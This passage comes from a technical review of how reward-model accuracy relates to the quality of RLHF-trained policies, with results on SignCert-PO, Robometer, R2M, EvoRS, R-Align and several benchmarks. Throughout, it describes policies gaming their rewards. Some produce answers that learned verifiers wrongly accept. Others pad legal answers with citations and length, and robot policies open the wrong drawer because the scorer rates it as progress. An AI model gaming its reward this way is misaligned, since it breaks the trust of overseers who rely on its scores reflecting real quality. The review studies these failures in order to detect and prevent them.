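| Pythia 1B, 116,000 pairs | SignCert-PO, $q = 0.4$ | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| Pythia 1B, 116,000 pairs | SignCert-PO, $q = 0.5$ | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Pythia 1B, 2.3 million pairs | Ordinary | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Pythia 1B, 2.3 million pairs | SignCert-PO, $q = 0.4$ | 69.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one pair per post | Ordinary | 65.8% | 66.9% |
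| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one pair per post | SignCert-PO, $q = 0.5$ | 71.7% | 53.6% |

(The Qwen runs were shorter and had a stronger KL penalty, so their accuracies aren't comparable with Pythia's. The results with 2.3 million pairs come from single runs.)

In the first setting, higher accuracy came with a much better policy. But with 2.3 million pairs, SignCert-PO raised accuracy by 9 points and lowered the win rate by 21. The same thing happened with Qwen on a smaller scale. A scorer can stay accurate because the policy hardly moves. If the policy never changed, accuracy and win rate would both stay at their starting levels. So an accuracy curve is hard to interpret without knowing how far the policy has moved and whether it has improved.

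### Unfamiliar outputs and similar outputs

Accuracy can fall for two reasons. The policy may produce responses unlike any in the scorer's training data, making the scorer's errors larger. Or the policy's responses may become so similar in quality that errors of the usual size are enough to put them in the wrong order.

The Gaussian model from the discussion of best-of-N shows why the accuracy figure can't distinguish between these. If the true reward has standard deviation $s_R$ and the scorer's error has standard deviation $s_\varepsilon$, the correlation between score and true reward is

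$$\rho = \frac{s_R}{\sqrt{s_R^2 + s_\varepsilon^2}}$$

and $\rho$ alone determines accuracy, as before. Only the ratio of the two standard deviations matters, so halving the spread of quality has the same effect as doubling the error:

| | Spread of true reward | Spread of error | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs whose true rewards differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 75% | 76% |
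| Responses become similar | 0.5 | 1 | 65% | 76% |
| Responses become unfamiliar | 1 | 2 | 65% | 64% |

Based on the last column, researchers can test why accuracy fell by comparing pairs from early and late in training that have the same gap in true reward. If accuracy on these pairs hasn't changed, the overall fall comes from there being more pairs with close true rewards. If it has fallen, the scorer has become worse at judging the policy's outputs.

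A second test is to retrain the scorer for the current policy's distribution. This should restore much of the accuracy lost because the policy's outputs were unfamiliar, but it can help less when those outputs now differ little in quality.

The true reward also helps identify the problem, because confusing two nearly equal responses lowers it only slightly. If similarity between the responses were the only problem, quality should level off rather than collapse.

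By the last two tests, unfamiliarity was a large part of the problem in the 1-billion-parameter run. Summary quality collapsed. For a post by a teenager who doesn't know how to let a girl down, the trained policy wrote a string of fragments separated by slashes, some of them repeated. The gold scorer rated it at −8.56, compared with −0.44 for the human summary. When Ono and colleagues retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples, correcting for the change in the policy's distribution, the final win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%. This result comes from a single run and measures win rate rather than accuracy, but the increase would be surprising if the summaries had merely become as good as one another.

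Another of their results fits the second cause better. SignCert-PO treats a sign as fragile if the summary's score is close to the group average, or if the summary's internal representation in the reward model is far from those of the other summaries. The first condition accounted for most of the differences in weight, and a version that used it alone reached a win rate of 54.3%, against 60.0% for the full method. However, a score close to the average shows only that the reward model rates the summaries about equally. Their true quality may differ a lot, and an unfamiliar summary can also score near the average.

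*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) emphasises that a policy's responses become more similar in quality as it improves. Most of them meet broad criteria such as helpfulness and clarity, and the remaining differences are specific to the prompt, such as one missed constraint or one flawed step. The paper notes that moving a little probability from response $y_j$ to response $y_i$ changes the expected score in proportion to the difference between their scores. If the scorer gives both the same score, training does not push the policy towards the better one. Similarity can therefore slow or stop improvement even when it does not make the policy worse.

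### Accurate verifiers that reward wrong answers

The comparison is cleaner in mathematics, because one can check the answers. A verifier compares the final answer in a response with a known reference answer. Rule-based verifiers use a program to do this, and learned verifiers use a language model. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) tested both kinds on fixed sets of responses and in reinforcement learning.

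The rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers because of their format, which also held back training. This problem grew as the policy got stronger. Learned verifiers were considerably more accurate on the fixed sets, but during training the policy learned to produce kinds of responses that they wrongly accepted, so the reward rose without correctness rising to match. Verifiers fine-tuned for the task were particularly vulnerable.

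Accuracy weights wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers equally, but they affect the policy differently. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer wastes a useful example and may teach the policy to use a format that the verifier recognises. Wrongly accepting an incorrect answer makes the policy more likely to produce others like it. A mistake that affects one response in ten thousand on a fixed set hardly changes the accuracy on that set, yet training can make that kind of response common. The risk is greatest on questions that the policy almost never answers correctly, because a wrongly accepted response may be the only one that earns a reward.

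### A reward for looking like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-written reward counts citations, legal terms and words, and ignores whether the answer is right. This scorer was never accurate, so the experiment doesn't show a scorer losing accuracy during training.

Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward and its correlation with the proxy both stayed near zero. Because this scorer never tracked the true reward, the experiment shows what optimising surface features does, but not how a good scorer fails.

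The true reward stayed roughly flat even though the share of correct answers on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Almost all of this drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses scores almost the same as one that never answers. The average on these questions was 0.50 − 0.40, or +0.10, before training and about +0.04 afterwards.

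Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, but their data support a more mundane explanation, that many responses were probably cut off before the answer. Responses had a limit of 256 tokens, the answer was supposed to come last, and the reward kept rising with length beyond the limit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish cut-off responses from a learned reluctance to answer, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

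The few answers that remained don't show whether legal reasoning got worse. About 35 of the 320 responses contained an answer, and 65.7% of these answers were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. But on a smaller test set, only one of five answers was correct.

### Good overall accuracy, poor accuracy where it mattered

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied Robometer, a learned reward model that scores a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. Its scores did carry real information. In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's internal state, which Robometer doesn't see, to classify each outcome as success, opening the wrong drawer, or another failure.

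On attempts by the policy before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all failures}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{other failures}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wrong-drawer share of all failures. The policy initially opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts and succeeded in 17.2%, so $\lambda$ was about 0.17. Accuracy on the other failures then works out at about 91%. Most of them made little progress and were easy to mark down, and they dominated the average.

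Training against the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer. On a physical robot, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the untrained policy and 10.0% for policies trained on task completion.

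A team that monitored only task success would have seen steady improvement. The usual sign of overoptimisation, a fall in the true reward while the score rises, didn't appear.

The formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy explains why both outcomes grew. That policy reweights each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small amount of optimisation changes the share $p_k$ of outcome $k$ by roughly

$$\Delta p_k \approx p_k\,\frac{\bar r_k - \bar r}{\beta}$$

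where $\bar r_k$ is the average score of that outcome and $\bar r$ the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. Wrong-drawer attempts didn't need to score higher than successes. They only needed to score higher than the many attempts in which the robot achieved almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task. The robot had to stack a particular cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so here stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked and didn't increase in the other two. Because they made the prediction in advance, this result is much better evidence for their explanation than if they had fitted the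 explanation afterwards.

This case doesn't quite fit either of the two causes of falling accuracy. Wrong-drawer attempts weren't unfamiliar outputs, since the policy made them before training, and they weren't close to successes in quality, since the task had failed. Training changed the mix of outcomes so that a known weakness of the scorer counted for more. Even if Robometer's accuracy on each kind of failure stayed the same, the new mix would lower its overall accuracy from 85% to about 79%. A comparison at a fixed gap in true reward would also show a fall, which one could mistake for an effect of unfamiliar outputs unless the comparison also separated kinds of failure.

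Luo and colleagues also based a repair on this rule. They re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, then scored the new images with Robometer, which they left unchanged. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.9 points. The repair requires knowing which feature earns the undeserved score and being able to remove it from the input, which is much easier in a simulator than in an essay.

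### Updating the scorer during training

When the policy's outputs change, an obvious response is to update the scorer too. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent with new human comparisons, but these are expensive to collect repeatedly. Newer methods try to avoid that expense, and they differ in which part of the scorer they update and where they get new information about quality.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates only a small part of the reward model after every training step. The final scoring layer and a new module change, while the large language model inside the reward model stays frozen. The new module takes the policy's hidden vectors for each response as input, which gives the scorer some information about how the policy has changed.

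R2M updates the scorer without new labels. In each group of responses to a prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the scorer ranks a bad response first, the update reinforces the mistake. A second term in the loss increases the differences between scores within a group, because responses late in training tend to get nearly identical scores.

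Judges other than the reward model rated the resulting policies higher. With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.4% with a frozen scorer to 34.5% with R2M. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer, using the scorer's own rankings but not the hidden vectors, the AlpacaEval win rate was 31.0%, but the win rate on summaries fell below the frozen scorer's, to 66.9%.

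The evidence on the scorer itself is weaker. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, but Huang and colleagues measured this on UltraFeedback's fixed test set, so the result doesn't show whether the updated scorer ranks the trained policy's outputs more accurately than the frozen scorer would.

DynamicRubric deals with close responses directly, using a two-part scorer. A generator reads a set of responses and writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for them, and a frozen verifier applies each criterion to each response. The generator trains on responses from the current policy, and then the policy trains on the resulting scores.

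One part of the generator's reward depends on how well its criteria separate the responses. A criterion met by a share $\bar v$ of the responses contributes in proportion to $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, which is zero when every response passes and highest when half of them do. Swapping every yes and no leaves this value unchanged, so a criterion that favours the worse responses can score as well as a useful one. The second part of the reward depends on whether the criteria also rank a separate list of responses in its known order. So although the criteria adapt to the new outputs, the information about which response is better still comes from a fixed dataset.

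*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports that 8-billion-parameter policies trained with its method did better than policies trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and that updated generators gave better supervision than outdated ones. The policies also improved on mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked and the result depends less on a judge's taste. In a live test in WeChat's search service, a model trained with the method led to more searches, more time spent and more positive reactions than the previous production model. This comparison supports the complete system but doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the scorer.

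*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating it. Its system can change the criteria, the way an LLM judge turns them into scores, and the rule that combines the scores. Every five training steps, a language-model agent examines recent responses and their scores, and proposes changes if it finds a problem. The system tests each proposal on the same responses and adopts it only if it fixes the problem without making reasonable scores worse.

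They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing and on role-play, with a Qwen3.5 model as the judge in training. Three other language models assessed the final policies:

| Reward system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final reward system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
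| Everything can change | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The fourth row is the most informative control. If the updates had helped only by producing a better scorer, using that scorer from the beginning should have worked at least as well, but the role-play policy ended slightly below the untrained one. A reward system that suited the policy late in training evidently worked poorly earlier on. The difference in writing was under one point, so the evidence for updating comes mainly from role-play.

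Li and colleagues also looked for signs of exploitation, using categories fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. On writing tasks, their rate rose from 7.7 in the untrained policy to 13.8 with fixed criteria, but fell to 6.5 with the full system. At most checkpoints, the changing scorer also agreed better with blind rankings of responses to the same prompt, which is direct evidence about its accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

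Outside judges and hidden categories guard against a policy that learns only to score well with its own scorer, but they protect less against errors that the judges share with that scorer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and scorer that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots instead of removing them. The agent, the training judge and all three outside judges in the *EvoRS* experiments are language models, so a weakness common to all of them could remain after every update without showing up in the final scores.

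## How well do benchmark scores predict the policy that results?

The direct test is to optimise the same policy against several scorers and check whether the more accurate ones produce better policies. With PPO or DPO this takes a lot of compute, because each scorer requires a full training run and adds only one point to the comparison. Four teams have run this test, and their results range from a strong positive relationship between accuracy and policy quality to a negative one.

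Studies use a correlation coefficient to summarise the relationship between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the data points follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Both are 1 for a perfect positive relationship and 0 for none. A negative value means more accurate reward models tended to produce worse policies.

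Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold scorer for the other nine. A model's accuracy was the share of *RewardBench* pairs it ranked in the same order as the gold scorer. They measured the outcome as the gain in gold score from optimising a policy against the model, divided by the gain from optimising against the gold scorer itself.

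Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained one policy with each of nine public reward models, and people voted on the results on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous chatbots. Malik and colleagues compared *RewardBench 2* scores with results from best-of-N and PPO. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied LLM judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

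| Study | Scorers | Optimisation | Measure of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Gold score | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO without a KL penalty | Gold score | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | Up to 0.80 on PPE, negative on *RewardBench* |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven task benchmarks | 0.87 |
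| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine task benchmarks | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three weakest scorers |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight task benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

(The two PPO figures for *RewardBench 2* come from applying Pearson's formula to the published scores.)

### Best-of-N results are fairly predictable

The largest study gives the strongest support for static benchmarks. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained only with supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The tasks covered mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning puzzles, instruction following and chat. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the responses it selected, although the benchmark's prompts don't overlap with those tasks.

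Scores on the factuality domain correlated most strongly with the overall result, and scores on the mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and code especially well. Wen and colleagues found similar specialisation with best-of-1,280 sampling. For mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs. A developer choosing a reward model for one subject should therefore look at its score on that subject rather than its average.

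Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. When they tried stronger ones, most of the 16 candidates were already correct, so it mattered less which one a scorer picked, and results on different tasks stopped correlating even with each other. The 0.87 figure therefore applies when the candidates differ a lot in quality. With a strong policy and easy questions, the choice of scorer matters less and a benchmark can predict less of the outcome.

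Wen and colleagues' result of 0.75 comes from a much wider search, so accuracy remains informative even there. But it doesn't determine the outcome. If two reward models agree on 80% of pairs, each is 80% accurate when the other serves as gold. Yet optimising against one model and judging with the other gave different outcomes when the two swapped roles.

The decline at large $N$ also depended on which reward model was the gold model. With a gold model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as $N$ grew, but with one trained on data with 15% of labels flipped, it eventually fell for nearly every scorer, including scorers of similar accuracy.

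### PPO results separate bad scorers from decent ones

In their PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. They trained it against 17 of their own reward models, ranging from good ones to ones deliberately spoiled with flipped preferences. For comparison, the public DPO version of the same model averages 60.3.

The three scorers with the lowest benchmark scores led to policies averaging 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4. Nine others, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, all led to averages between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit. Malik and colleagues point out that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported something similar, with reward models of different benchmark accuracies performing about equally well in PPO.

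The remaining five scorers had high benchmark scores and disappointing PPO results. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu but learned only from a preference dataset called Skywork, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data. Here are five scorers trained with the same learning rate for one pass over the data, followed by one trained with a much higher learning rate for three passes:

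| Scorer's starting model | Preference data | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

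The scorer in the first row had the highest benchmark score of all 17 and the best result with best-of-16, but with PPO it came fifteenth and improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The scorer in the last row had a benchmark score 23 points lower, but its PPO policy was almost 6 points better.

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to lineage, meaning whether the scorer and the policy descend from the same model. The first four rows support this, because the gap appears even when both scorers were trained on the same data. The gap also remained under a weaker KL penalty. However, the two lineages are closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both fine-tuned from the same base model. The team used only scorers that share the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment didn't cover scorers from more distant model families.

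The evidence for the lineage effect also comes from three scorers, all built from one starting model, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause. It does show that the failure is specific to the combination of scorer and policy. The Llama-based scorers chose better among 16 of Tulu's responses than any other scorer did, and failed only when training changed those responses. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

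All of these PPO figures come from the best intermediate version of the policy across several training settings. Measuring at that point is reasonable for a developer who monitors true quality and can stop training at the right moment. But the figures leave out any later decline in quality, which can differ greatly between two reward models with equally good peaks.

With PPO, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61, lower than with best-of-N. For each gold scorer, they also ranked the nine policies and took one divided by the rank of the policy from the most accurate scorer. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking a scorer at random would give 0.31, so choosing by accuracy was better than chance but often missed the best scorer.

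### Human votes on policies trained with DPO

The outcome that matters for a chatbot is often whether people prefer it, and Frick and colleagues measured this directly. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored every response with each of the nine reward models. For each reward model and prompt, they used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a random position in the ranking as the rejected one. They then trained one policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs.

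Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes between the two. The untrained starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies clearly beat it, and four others scored slightly below it, within the margin of error.

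PPE has two kinds of test data. The first is 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 well-known models, labelled by Arena visitors. The second is the pools of automatically checked responses that Gui and colleagues later used in their study of best-of-N. Accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of the final ranking, with a correlation of about 0.77. Among the subjects in the automatically checked data, mathematics predicted the ranking best.

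By contrast, scores on the original *RewardBench* had a negative correlation with the votes. This may be partly because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine popular, recent reward models that scored highly on *RewardBench*, since these would be the hardest to tell apart. Among reward models that all do well on a benchmark, the remaining differences in score can reflect how much developers tuned for it. The result therefore shows that *RewardBench* was a poor way to choose among the leading reward models of the time, but not that it is useless for rejecting weak ones.

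Another measure compared two rankings of the 20 chatbots that wrote the responses in the human-labelled pairs, one implied by a reward model's scores on those pairs and the other taken from human votes. The agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. A reward model may be able to rank the chatbots by recognising the style of the stronger ones, but this is little help in choosing between two responses from the same model, as the scorers had to do when labelling the DPO data.

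Frick and colleagues also found that a scorer's results on its weaker categories of prompts predicted the resulting policy's performance better than its average across categories did. When they moved from the average towards each scorer's lowest category, the correlation between accuracy and policy performance rose to a peak of 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category, so strength in other categories doesn't compensate for it.

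### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two LLM judges with nearly equal accuracy on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model specialised for judging, scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from *RewardBench 2*, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human preferences. The team used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B improved at first and then got much worse.

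To look for the cause, they examined the judges' written reasons. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and gives a few tips in a bulleted list, while response B is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The judge's verdict and the reference verdict are both A, but the judge's reason is the bulleted list, while the reference reason is the sympathy. Ordinary accuracy counts the judge's verdict as correct, but during training a policy could earn the same reward by adding bullets to unsympathetic answers.

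Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. To measure it, they had another model, Gemini-3-Pro, write a reference explanation for each pair and then decide whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. If $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $S$ the share of its correct verdicts with a mismatched reason, their fidelity score is

$$F = A\,(1 - S)$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a mismatched reason for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. Their fidelity scores were therefore 30.6% and 44.5%, although their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

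The team also trained its own judges, some rewarded for a correct verdict and others, using a method called R-Align, rewarded only if the explanation also matched. They then used these judges, and Qwen3 models without this training, to train Qwen3-8B policies. During PPO, a policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its response to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length.

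| Judge used in training | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score | Policy's average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

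With RRM-32B included, accuracy correlated with the policy's average at 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on *RewardBench 2* and 0.22 on PPE. The fidelity score's correlations were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for plain accuracy, and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still predicts better, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor. Even with RRM-32B included, the most accurate judge on HelpSteer3 and *RewardBench 2* also produced the best policy. Accuracy can therefore identify the best judge even when the correlation is low, because the correlation also depends on the order of the other judges.

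RRM-32B is still a real failure of the kind developers want to avoid, and it was foreseeable from the fidelity score but not from accuracy. A milder counterexample points the other way. Rewarding the 14B judge for verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet its policy was 0.3 points better than the one trained with the original judge.

The fidelity score also depends on Gemini-3-Pro, the model that defines good reasons. Lai and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones on 53 examples and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. But there can be more than one valid reason to prefer a response, so a judge may lose points for a sound explanation that omits what Gemini-3-Pro identified as decisive.

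### Which test responses and prompts predict best

If the problem is that optimisation changes the responses, accuracy on the policy's own responses ought to predict better than accuracy on those of other models. Wen and colleagues tested this by sampling new pairs from four models and letting the gold scorer label them. These are the Spearman correlations with the outcome, where the policy was always Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

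| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy before optimisation) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original *RewardBench* responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

Using the policy's own responses had no consistent advantage, giving the best prediction for PPO but the worst for best-of-N. Sampling the test responses repeatedly changed most of these figures by about 0.04, so several of the differences are within noise.

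This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a scorer can do well on one model's programs and badly on another's. The flipped labels may explain the difference. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse at almost everything, so any reasonable set of pairs will show which reward models are noisiest. Public reward models, by contrast, differ in their training data and starting models, and may have weaknesses that only certain responses expose. The experiment also took its "own" responses from the policy before optimisation, so it didn't test accuracy on responses from the trained policy.

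The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. When Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score, the pairs that best predicted best-of-N results had a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one, while the pairs that best predicted PPO results had a very good chosen response and a middling rejected one. They suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to compare higher-quality responses.

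Adding more responses per prompt also helped. Five responses to each prompt give ten pairs, and the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, only best-of-N benefited. Other ways of scoring the five-response rankings gave similar results to accuracy, except for calibration error, which measures whether score gaps match the probability of being right. It barely correlated with the outcome (0.17 and 0.06).

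The choice of test prompts also affects the correlation. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts while still evaluating the policy on the originals. The correlation for PPO fell steadily, even when the rewriting changed only the wording. Paraphrasing had less effect on the correlation for best-of-N.

### Why the correlations differ so much

One reason is the range of scorers. Suppose that accuracy and outcome have a straight-line relationship with correlation $r$, and a second study uses scorers whose accuracies have only a fraction $u$ of the original spread. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the second study should find

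$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.87$ and a third of the spread, $r'$ is 0.51. A 10-point difference in accuracy would be as informative as before, but the study would contain few such differences. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced flipped labels with other sources of variation. The correlation was much lower among reward models trained on different amounts of the same data than among those of very different sizes. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy.

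Range alone can't explain the PPO results for *RewardBench 2*, because PPO performance there rises steeply with benchmark score among bad scorers and then levels off. Removing the worst scorer lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.21. Removing the next two as well gives −0.72, mainly because the Llama-based scorers have the highest benchmark scores and poor PPO results. For the 14 remaining scorers, the correlation with best-of-16 results is still 0.66. So the correlation depends heavily on how the scorers are used, even when the scorers and the benchmark stay the same.

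Most of these figures are imprecise because they come from few policies. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is 0.22 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.77 from nine policies, and −0.53 to 0.88 for one of 0.37 from seven policies. The interval for 0.87 from 113 scorers is only 0.82 to 0.91, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of those scorers are variants of the same recipe. Wen and colleagues use 90 combinations of scorer and gold scorer, but these come from only ten reward models and ten policies per optimiser.

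Training adds noise. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty twice with the same reward models. The Spearman correlation was 0.61 in the run for the main result and 0.48 in the run for a comparison of penalties. In the data from Malik and colleagues, two scorers with the same listed training settings led to PPO averages of 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two thirds of the range among the nine decent scorers of the matching lineage, so nobody could expect a benchmark to predict the order within this group.

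Voting noise was a minor source of uncertainty in the Arena experiment. Each score had a margin of error of about 10 points, so voting noise alone would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.96. But Frick and colleagues trained just one policy per reward model, so they couldn't measure how much repeating the DPO run would have changed the ranking.

A benchmark can look more predictive than it would be in ordinary use when it shares prompts with the policy's training or evaluation. Wen and colleagues used the same *RewardBench* prompts to measure accuracy and outcomes. In the Arena experiment, most of the DPO training prompts came from the same collection of 50,000 Arena conversations as PPE's human-labelled pairs, and visitors to the same website then judged the policies. A developer with different users might find a weaker relationship between benchmark scores and policy quality. However,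 the result for *RewardBench 2* with best-of-16 shows that a benchmark can predict well without shared prompts.

Finally, three of the four teams were testing their own benchmark or measure. Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measure and subject against only nine policies, so the best combination would look good partly by luck. Two of the seven judges in the *R-Align* correlation had been directly rewarded in training for what the fidelity score measures. Malik and colleagues, however, published a PPO result that counts against their own benchmark, which makes that result more credible.

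They also independently tested PPE by running it on their 17 scorers. Among the 14 left after excluding the three weakest, accuracy on PPE's human preferences had a correlation of −0.29 with the PPO results. So the measure that best predicted human votes after DPO did not predict which scorers would do better for PPO with a different policy and different tasks.

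## Why can equally accurate scorers train very different policies?

Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart two scores are and where in the ranking a mistake occurs. Training can be sensitive to both.

### The distance between scores

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and so does DPO when a scorer labels the pairs. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust each sampled response's probability according to its advantage over the policy's average score $\bar r$. If the policy is a lookup table, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

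$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

so the size of the advantage matters. Here are two invented scorers that rank four responses perfectly and use the whole range from −1 to 1:

| Response | Sharp scorer | Flat scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Weak | −0.8 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the policy gives each of the first three responses a third of the time and almost never writes gibberish. Best-of-4 then returns the excellent response 80% of the time with either scorer. But under policy-gradient training, the excellent response's logit rises 45 times faster with the sharp scorer than with the flat one (a rate of 0.30 versus 0.0067).

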